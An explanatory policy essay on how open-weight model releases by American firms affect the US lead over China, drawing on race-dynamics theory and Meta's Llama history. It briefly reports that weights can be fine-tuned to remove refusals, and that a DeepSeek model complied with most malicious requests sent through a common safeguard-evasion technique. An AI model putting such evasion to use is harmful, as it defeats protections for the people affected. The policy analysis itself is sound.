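# How open-weight releases by American firms affect the US lead in AI

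## Open weights and the case for a national lead

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. American firms such as Meta, OpenAI and Google have published such models, and so have Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Developers in the United States and China also build the world's most capable models, and many people in American government and industry want the United States to stay ahead. Some of them want this partly for safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to deal with a dangerous system without falling behind its rival. When an American firm publishes a model close to the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given date), Chinese developers can use it too. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such releases reduce the American lead, and by how much.

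### What a firm publishes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A firm with a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, so it can monitor requests, ban users, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. A firm that publishes the weights gives up all of these powers.

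"Open-weight" means less than "open source". A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and data, and no restrictions on use. Most developers who publish weights hold back the code and data, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. Weights alone give a rival developer a finished model at one level of ability, but not the data, code or computer chips it would need to make the next one.

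Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour or add a skill, for a small part of the original cost. A user might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities, does not require the weights. *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of closed American models. Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent distillation, but it lets the developer close the accounts used for it, which is not possible once people run the model on their own machines.

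Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep and share them. Firms and researchers have reasons to accept this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists benefits of open weights including distributing power, reducing single points of failure and making models easier to study for safety research.

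### Counting a lead in months

Analysts usually express the gap between two countries as a lag, the number of months the follower takes to match a capability the leader has reached. The research group Epoch AI measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score per model. For any given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score to date, finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, allowing a difference of one point, and counts the days in between. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months and the longest in the series. The average lag was seven months in data through December 2025.

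A national lead measured in months depends partly on how catching up is defined and how fast the leader is improving. In a similar calculation for open-weight against closed models in early 2026, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores, and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, against 6 points a year for models without that ability. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was eight points, which amounts to about seven months at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower, so a country's lag can halve even if it gets no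 closer in ability.

The size of the measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking. It found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. That same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a front-end coding test, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then found Kimi K3 far behind on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails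 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The United States could be described as a few months ahead of China on models, but other measures give different answers. It holds about 70% of the world's AI computing power, nearly five times China's share of about 15%, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*. It trails in robot installations, since China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to a Stanford AI Index figure cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*

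### Spending a lead on safety

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a plain version of the safety argument in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. If the two countries are level, he argued, both will push on, because the technology is worth too much to either of them. If the United States is two years ahead, it can perhaps use six months of that to make its own systems safe, and it will still be ahead afterwards. This is what it means to spend a lead. In steps:

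1. Developers need time to find and correct the dangers of a new model, and close competition discourages them from taking it.
2. If American and Chinese developers are level, neither side will slow down alone, because the other would pull ahead.
3. If the United States is some months ahead, its developers can slow down by up to that many months and keep first place.
4. Given the chance, they will use at least part of that time for safety work.
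5. So whatever lengthens the American lead makes room for safety work, and whatever shortens it takes room away.

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic writes that it may be possible to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the government stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to foreign data centres and curbs distillation. In its good scenario for 2028, China does not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply. Anthropic bases its optimism on America's advantage in computing power, citing a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

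The paper also argues directly for the second premise, that with Chinese labs level or close behind, firms in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Alongside this claim, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they do not show that a closer race made any American firm less careful.

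The third premise depends on the usable lead, meaning how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stood still. This can differ from the measured lead, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by a group of AI forecasters, puts the measured American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a United States that had halted, since much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. That estimate is an informed guess. If it is right, the usable lead is longer than the measured one, but it would still cover only the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

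The 2028 paper contains little about the fourth premise. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has used much of it. The lead gives democracies time to set rules and norms.

Anthropic does not draw the conclusion about American open weights either. Its three recommendations concern chips, distillation and exports, and it discusses open weights only as something Chinese labs release. Amodei had drawn the conclusion himself in the 2025 interview, saying he did not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release. He added that neither would be a concern for a weaker model, so the argument depends heavily on how close a published model is to the frontier.

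### A lead in what?

Critics object that "lead" has no fixed meaning, and that advocates claim a lead brings security without showing that it does. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it will last. One country may have the best model while another has more factories, more energy or better robots, and a higher benchmark score does not by itself enable a country to produce drones. He also cites a warning that Chinese leaders might act first, against Taiwan or the American AI effort, if they thought American firms were close to a decisive advantage. In that case, a longer lead would give the United States more time but also increase the danger.

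In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the link between models and power on historical grounds. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Ding answers that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and that China is slow to adopt technology it already has, with its businesses using cloud computing at half the American rate. He grants that AI may spread faster if it begins to speed up its own development. He also doubts that a large American lead makes outcomes safer, and formal models of technology races give this view some support.

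The charge of vagueness is only partly fair to Anthropic. The company separates four fronts of competition (model quality, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience), and it concedes that a country with weaker models could win on adoption. Computer security gives supporters of the argument one good concrete example of how a lead turns into security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AISI describes the time before an open-weight model reaches the same level as time for defenders to prepare. In this case the ability has been measured, the benefit arrived within weeks, and a lead of a few months plainly matters.

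The argument does not apply to military domination, where the critics' point still holds. It also concerns a different gap from the one Anthropic wants to widen. The defenders' time runs out when any firm, whether Chinese or American, publishes a comparable model without safeguards.

### One lead, many firms

A national lead belongs to a country, but each firm decides alone whether to publish its weights. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies at least have a way out, because one law can bind them all. Without such a law, they are in the same position as the labs considering a slowdown in the July 2026 Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer joint restraint.

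Suppose one American firm is ten months ahead of the best Chinese developer and plans to use six of those months for safety work. A second American firm, four months behind the first, publishes its weights. Chinese developers now have a model only four months behind the leader. The second firm has acted as a spoiler by removing the six months of the lead that the first firm had set aside for safety. It is less certain that the first firm would lose its place by pausing, because Chinese developers have the second firm's model but may not have the means to improve on it.

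The example contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that American releases shrink the gap between the US and China. Supporting it would require evidence that Chinese developers built on American weights, and that they would not have got as far in the same time through their own training or by distilling closed models. The claim is harder to support because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all the leading Chinese models are themselves open-weight, while the American models at the frontier are closed.

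The other claim is that once one firm releases a model's weights, other firms cannot keep that model's capabilities out of circulation by withholding their own models, and have less reason to give up sales by trying. This could be true even if Chinese engineers learned nothing from American models. But a Chinese release would have the same effect. The claim counts against American open weights only where the American model was close to the frontier and no comparable model was already free to download.

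## The theory of openness and AI races, 2013–2022

Whether a spoiler does any harm depends on how a leader behaves when its lead shrinks, and on how much a rival gains from a model it can download. Most of the theory about leaders predates Meta's Llama releases, which began in 2023, and mostly concerns other kinds of openness, so it needs some adapting before it applies to weights. The rival's gain can largely be calculated, and depending on the numbers, a release can have a large effect, a small one or none.

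### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
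- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second-best team.

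To see why, suppose the leader picks safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by dropping its safety to just under *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it doesn't undercut the leader, the leader wins and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* without being undercut, or full safety if Δ/*e* exceeds 1.

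With an enmity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the margin halves to 0.3, the leader still wins, but its safety level falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%.

Halving a lead does not always make the leader take fewer precautions. With enmity at 0.8, a leader whose margin fell from 2 to 1 would still take full precautions, because the margin would still exceed the enmity. If enmity were only 0.3, the leader would take full precautions at a margin of 0.6 and also at 0.3. In this model, shortening a lead is dangerous only when the lead was already short relative to how badly the rivals want to beat each other.

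No team in the model publishes anything. The nearest equivalent to publishing weights is raising the capability of every team behind the publisher to roughly the publisher's level. Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up, whatever country the runner-up is in. If the runner-up is an American spoiler and releases its weights, a Chinese developer further behind catches up with it, but Δ does not change, and neither does the leader's safety. Taken literally, the model therefore does not support the complaint about spoilers.

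The complaint applies again if enmity can differ between pairs of teams, which Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out. Suppose the domestic follower is 0.3 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.2, and the foreign team is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The domestic follower puts no limit on the leader's precautions, since 0.3/0.2 is more than 1, while the foreign team limits them to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Once the domestic follower publishes and the foreign team catches up with it, the limit drops to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The argument therefore holds only if American firms mind each other's success much less than Chinese developers mind it. That is a fair assumption about the two governments, but less obviously true of firms competing for the same customers.

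A release might also bring in new competitors. With enmity and μ both at 1 and all capabilities public, the model's average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Similarly, later work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to the literature summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

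The best-known result in the 2013 paper is that knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same settings, the risk is only 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that public information is on balance safer than private information, except where a small advantage in performance nearly decides the race. States that learn about their rivals may find they are far apart and compete less hard, or find they are close and drop their precautions. An open-weight model reveals what its maker can do, but rivals can learn much the same by paying to use a closed model, so revealing capability is probably a minor effect of open weights.

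Each team also chooses its safety level only once. The model leaves out any chance to pause, learn or respond, which is mainly what a safety-minded leader wants to do with its lead.

### What openness does to a leader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three authors, wrote directly about openness and pausing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and research ideas as they come. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front and the race will be closer.

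He saw two dangers in a closer race. First, some safety work may be possible only once a system is nearly finished. If that work takes six months and a rival is less than six months behind, a team that stops to do it may lose the lead to a less careful one. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Second, making a system safe may make it perform worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could accept that, and only for a while.

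But openness also spreads power. It makes one company or a small group less likely to capture most of the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Bostrom took this point seriously but doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same published code may share the same flaw. And if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers is more likely to contain one that attacks.

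It is also unclear who would gain the power. When algorithms are free, computing power matters more, and governments and rich companies have most of it. But if the last step to advanced AI were one clever idea added to shared knowledge, openness would improve a small group's chances.

Openness might make a race less intense, because developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to put speed first. In the 2013 model, this would mean lower enmity. The leader's safety in that model is Δ/*e*, its margin divided by enmity, so openness that halved both would leave safety unchanged. A single release by one American firm is unlikely to reduce enmity in this way, since it gives foreign rivals no assurance about the next model.

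Bostrom noticed a similar problem of timing. Openness has little downside while advanced AI is far off, because ideas published early will have spread anyway by the time they matter. A developer could therefore start open and close up later. But if it keeps the right to do so, it has made no real commitment to share, and that commitment was one of the main attractions of openness. Amodei's remark that he would not worry about a weaker model reaching China fits Bostrom's point that early openness has little downside.

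Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He considered the loss of the ability to pause an important drawback of openness, and weighed it against the benefit of letting outsiders examine advanced systems, who may see dangers that a developer has convinced itself to dismiss.

### When catching up makes a race safer

Both works treat a closer race as more dangerous, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a draft paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a closer race is sometimes safer.

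In their model, two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. It also decides each period whether to deploy and how capable a version to use. Deploying the most capable version it can build carries a high risk of disaster. Deploying a version one step below that carries a lower risk, and at level 3 there is no risk left. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by its enmity, *e*, which is less than 1.

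A laggard at level 1 has no safe option, because anything it deploys is at the limit of what it understands. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy something just as capable with a margin for safety. Catching up therefore makes each gamble safer, but it may also tempt a state to gamble when it would otherwise have waited. Which effect is larger depends on enmity multiplied by how effective the level-1 technology is:

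- If the product is low, both states wait for level 3 and there is no risk, whether or not the laggard catches up.
- If it is in the middle range, the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys once it has caught up. Catching up raises the risk.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles even from behind, and may push the leader into gambling first. Catching up lowers the risk.

In one worked example, a state runs an 11% risk of disaster if it deploys at its limit and a 1% risk if it deploys one step below. At those risks, an enmity of 0.1 is too low for any state to deploy early.

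The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind is tempted to cut a corner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the claim about laggards, though only for a simplified race.

The effect of an open-weight release would depend on where the rival started. A release could make a hopeless laggard competitive, which Stafford and colleagues expect to raise the risk, or bring a desperate and capable rival closer to the leader, which could lower it. They say much the same about a world where hacking makes secrets impossible to keep, and add that a state with a temporary lead in such a world would have a reason to use it quickly.

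The reassuring case fits open weights poorly, however. In this theoretical model, catching up makes the laggard more cautious because it has learned more about the technology and can leave a margin for safety. Someone who downloads an AI model gets its abilities at once, and may understand it no better than the technology they had before. Studying it may help, but only after they have the abilities.

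A leader can also trade its knowledge for concessions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They find that this bargain can sometimes enforce itself. When a firm publishes its weights, the laggard gets them unconditionally, and the firm's government can no longer offer them in a trade.

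### One firm is enough

All of this assumes that somebody publishes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes why somebody might, even if publishing is harmful. In the paper's model, several people can each do something that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the act would do good or harm, and the estimates contain random errors. A harmful act happens if even one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

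If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value of the act is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the act beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

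If five American firms each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a near-frontier model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the 10% is a yearly figure and stays constant, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 79%.

The firms do not decide independently, although these figures assume they do. They watch the same rivals, read the same safety evaluations and answer to the same government. If each firm has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 10% if all five would publish in the same circumstances, and 50% if each would publish only when no other firm had.

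Treating the firms as identical also hides how much can depend on one of them. If one firm has a 40% chance of releasing its model and the other four have 2.5% each, the average is still 10% and the chance of at least one release is 46%, not far from before. But the practical problem is quite different, because whether a release happens now depends mostly on one firm. Real firms differ in this way, since a company that makes its money from advertising or hardware gives up less by publishing its model than one that sells access to it.

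The profit motive is a further complication, because the unilateralist's curse describes people who all want the common good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that self-interested people can also go wrong because what is good for them may be bad for everyone. A firm might publish its weights to win over developers or undercut a competitor's prices, even if it judged the risks correctly.

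The 2016 paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should discuss the matter, hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or at least demand stronger evidence than they would if no one else could act. In one mathematical version, where an act is as likely to be good as bad, a person deciding alone could act on any estimate of its value above zero, but each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often treat the curse as a flaw in collective action itself, even though someone who knows about it can allow for it.

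National law is one institution that firms could defer to, and Amodei had it in mind when he said that a single law could bind all Western companies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may only shift the problem from firms to countries. If every firm obeys its own country's law, the country most favourable to release decides for everyone. An American ban on open weights would stop the five firms from releasing them but would not stop the Chinese firms.

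The curse also applies only if the act really is harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that the historical record does not obviously favour conformity, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of what they were doing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession. Supporters of open weights can accept all the mathematics and still welcome the fact that one firm is enough to release a model's weights.

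### How far a release moves a rival

How much harm the one firm does depends on what the rival already had. As a simple illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rival's effective lag, in months behind the leader, is the smaller of two figures: the lag of its own models, and the lag of the best weights it can download plus the time it needs to adapt them.

| Case | Rival's own lag | Lag of best downloadable weights | Time to adapt | Effective lag |
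|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful to download | 9 | none | none | 9 |
| American follower publishes | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Same, but the rival is already close | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Same, but the model is very hard to put to use | 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

In the second case, the release cuts the rival's lag from nine months to five. In the third, it changes nothing because the rival already has a better model. Most estimates for 2026 put China less than nine months behind, so the third case is plausible.

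The best downloadable weights may come from outside the US. If a model five months behind the leader was already free to download, the rival was only six months behind before the American firm published, so the release shortens its lag by one month instead of four.

A rival's "own" lag should also account for everything it can get by other means. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same rule in a fuller model, in which an actor gains a capability when it finds a substitute or when it can put the released weights to use, whichever comes first. The routes to a substitute include independent development, theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and foreign releases. If a Chinese lab could get to six months behind by distilling closed American models, the release in the second case gains it one month.

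Commey argues that withholding weights for safety can delay defenders more than the adversaries a firm wants to slow down, because those adversaries often have more routes to a substitute. In his baseline, which uses illustrative figures, a sophisticated adversary takes an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute, while an ordinary defender, such as a small security team, takes about 1.43. After one year, there is a 39% chance that the adversary still has no comparable model and a 50% chance that the defender doesn't. This does not settle whether to publish, since a release also helps opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute.

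Adaptation time varies just as much between users. The Chinese firm Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so a hospital that downloads the weights may never be able to use them. A major AI developer probably has the machines already, which makes the fourth case in the table unlikely for the rivals that matter to the national lead.

### A leader that pauses

In the table, the leader moves at a steady pace. Suppose instead that it stops for six months to do safety work, when a domestic follower is four months behind and a foreign rival is nine months behind. Both keep making one month of progress per month.

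If the follower keeps its weights private, it passes the paused leader in the fourth month and is two months ahead when the six-month pause ends. The foreign rival is still three months behind the paused leader at that point. The pausing firm has lost first place to another American firm, so the United States still leads by five months.

If the follower publishes each new model as soon as the model is ready, and the foreign rival needs one month to adapt it, the rival is always one month behind the follower. The rival catches up with the paused leader in the fifth month. By the end of the pause, it is one month ahead of the leader and one month behind the best American model. Publication cuts the US lead at that point from five months to one.

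The pausing firm's domestic follower overtakes it after four months whatever either of them publishes, so a firm worried about its own position has reason not to pause for longer than that. If the follower releases its weights, a firm that cares only about staying ahead of China can pause for less than five months, instead of nearly nine.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race in which the leader may pause. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed, slower rate. When the leader's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races throughout. Anything that brings the follower closer, including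 an AI model it can download, would shorten the pause.

But the pause can continue once the two firms are level. In this equilibrium, both then hold back unless they are already far beyond the safe level. If the danger is low, firms only race. If it is moderate, they may either race or hold back together, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a lead would make it easier to slow down, but the two countries could do so without one as long as both believed in the danger and could see what the other was doing. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models.

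### Having a model and making the next one

A single release has a more complicated effect than the follower's monthly releases in the pause example. Suppose the follower publishes once, on the day the pause begins, and keeps its later models private. A month later, the rival has a model that was four months behind the leader on the day of release. The effect after that depends on whether the rival can build on the model.

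If the rival can use the released model but not improve on it, it stays at that model's level until its own research catches up in the fifth month. From then on, its best model is as advanced as it would have been without the release, and it ends the pause three months behind the paused leader. If the rival can build on the downloaded model at its old pace, it reaches the paused leader in the fifth month and ends the pause a month ahead, as it would have if the follower had published everything.

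A release permanently shortens the lead only if it moves a rival's whole programme forward. Giving a rival a few months' use of a better model may still be serious, for instance if the model is good at finding software flaws.

Open weights give a developer a finished model, but not the computing power, data or know-how to train the next one. They do help somewhat with data and know-how, because the developer can use the model to generate training data, distil it into a smaller one, or study its design. Bostrom wrote about a different kind of openness, the publication of algorithms, which helps a rival build its next system but does not give it a finished one.

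Stafford and colleagues cite the point that thieves who steal the design of a physical weapon still need materials and a factory to build it, while thieves who steal the code of a cyberweapon have the weapon itself. Model weights are like that code for anyone who wants to use the model, but for anyone who wants to compete with its maker, they are more like one of a factory's products than the factory itself.

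American export controls on AI chips aim to slow a rival's training. NTIA's *Geopolitical considerations*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that open weights could let rival countries get around such controls. A country that downloads a model can use it without having the chips needed to train it, but the download helps much less in getting around the controls to train the next model.

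### When the downloaded model does research

That division weakens if the downloaded model is good at AI research, because the rival then gains both a better model and a way to speed up its own work.

Suppose a downloaded model makes the rival's research 20% faster. If the leader has paused, the rival closes a nine-month gap in seven and a half months instead of nine. If the leader continues at its old pace, the rival gains only a fifth of a month each month and would need almost four years to catch up. The leader presumably uses its own models for research too, and has better ones. If they make its research 30% faster, the gap grows. The rival's extra speed therefore hurts the leader most when the leader is using its lead to slow down, because it then gets no benefit from its own models' ability to speed up research.

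The rival's gain should again be measured against what it would have had otherwise. If its own best model already made its research 15% faster, the better model lets it catch up with a paused leader about ten days sooner. Computing power also limits the gain, because the rival needs chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas.

Bostrom expected openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He was writing about people sharing code and ideas with other people, who still had to do the work themselves. A model that does part of the work helps more, and its effect could compound, as faster research produces a better model that speeds up research again. But the rival must be able to train that better model, so even here a release helps a country with plenty of chips more than one short of them.

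## Meta's Llama releases and their foreign users, 2023–2024

Meta did more than any other American firm in 2023 and 2024 to make strong open-weight models available. In about a year and a half, it went from sharing weights with approved researchers to publicly releasing a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese developers used the Llama models in several ways, and some described their work in enough detail to show how much it relied on Meta's models.

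### From a research release to a flagship

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, or weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that Meta trained the largest in about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, using only publicly available data. The 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single chip and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. The largest model was competitive with the best models Google had described, though it scored a few points lower on exam questions.

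Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented base models and versions tuned for conversation, and this time Meta let most businesses use them free of charge. Meta's terms require services with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence, and they forbid anyone from using the models for warfare, espionage or weapons development, according to the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, wrote that Llama 2 did not qualify because of such restrictions, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says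 Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*.

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and in July it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion. Training that version took almost fifty times as much compute as training the largest Llama 2 model, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Release | Largest model | Training text | Training compute | Who could use it |
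|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 65 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion tokens | about 5 × 10^23 operations | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 8 × 10^23 | Almost anyone, with limits on use |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost anyone, with limits on use |

The compute figures for the two earlier models are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). For Llama 3.1, this rule gives the same figure as Meta's own.

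In Meta's tests, Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 89.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was further behind Claude on graduate-level science questions, scoring 51.1 against 59.4. Meta described the model as on par with GPT-4 and close to the state of the art.

### Why Meta gave the models away

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the decision mainly to his experience with phones. Meta reaches most of its users through devices and app stores that Apple and Google control, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as well, according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024). If outside developers built on Llama, their tools and improvements would work with Meta's systems, and Meta would have more say in how the industry developed.

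Meta also risked few sales by releasing Llama. It was building the model anyway for its Instagram and WhatsApp assistant, which Zuckerberg said had hundreds of millions of users. A free alternative hurts OpenAI and Anthropic much more because they sell access to their models. Sceptics in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) thought Meta, a latecomer to AI, released its models mainly to hurt these rivals and disrupt the field. Fortune (2024) called the release of Llama 2 the start of "a remarkable comeback" for the company.

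None of these reasons concerns China. Meta had a commercial motive to publish its models regardless of what other American firms hoped to do with a national lead, so it fits the description of a potential spoiler well. The same motive could lead it to stop publishing. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 he was writing about the risks of superintelligence.

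### Zuckerberg's argument about China

Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Llama 3.1 came out. Legislators in California and Washington were then considering bills that could have restricted such releases. Part of the essay responded to the worry that open weights help China. According to TIME magazine, Zuckerberg argued that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from being able to stop it from stealing their weights. He concluded that a few big companies and America's adversaries would have closed models, while startups, universities and small businesses would not. He also argued that closing models would slow American innovation and make it more likely that the United States would not lead at all.

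The argument depends mostly on the claim that China could steal any leading model soon after its completion. If it could, publication would give China nothing new, but American firms would also have no lead to protect, and Chinese products should have kept pace. Instead, Chinese companies took fourteen months to pass GPT-4. Chinese security services might have used a stolen copy in secret, which could matter for espionage or war, but theft was evidently not keeping Chinese companies at the frontier.

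A stolen model also reaches fewer people than a released one. An agency that steals a model has reasons to hide it and probably has to work out how to run it without help. A published model is available to every company and laboratory at once, with instructions and software. A company can also improve weak security. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile actors could easily steal the technology, but "his solution is to just give it to them for free."

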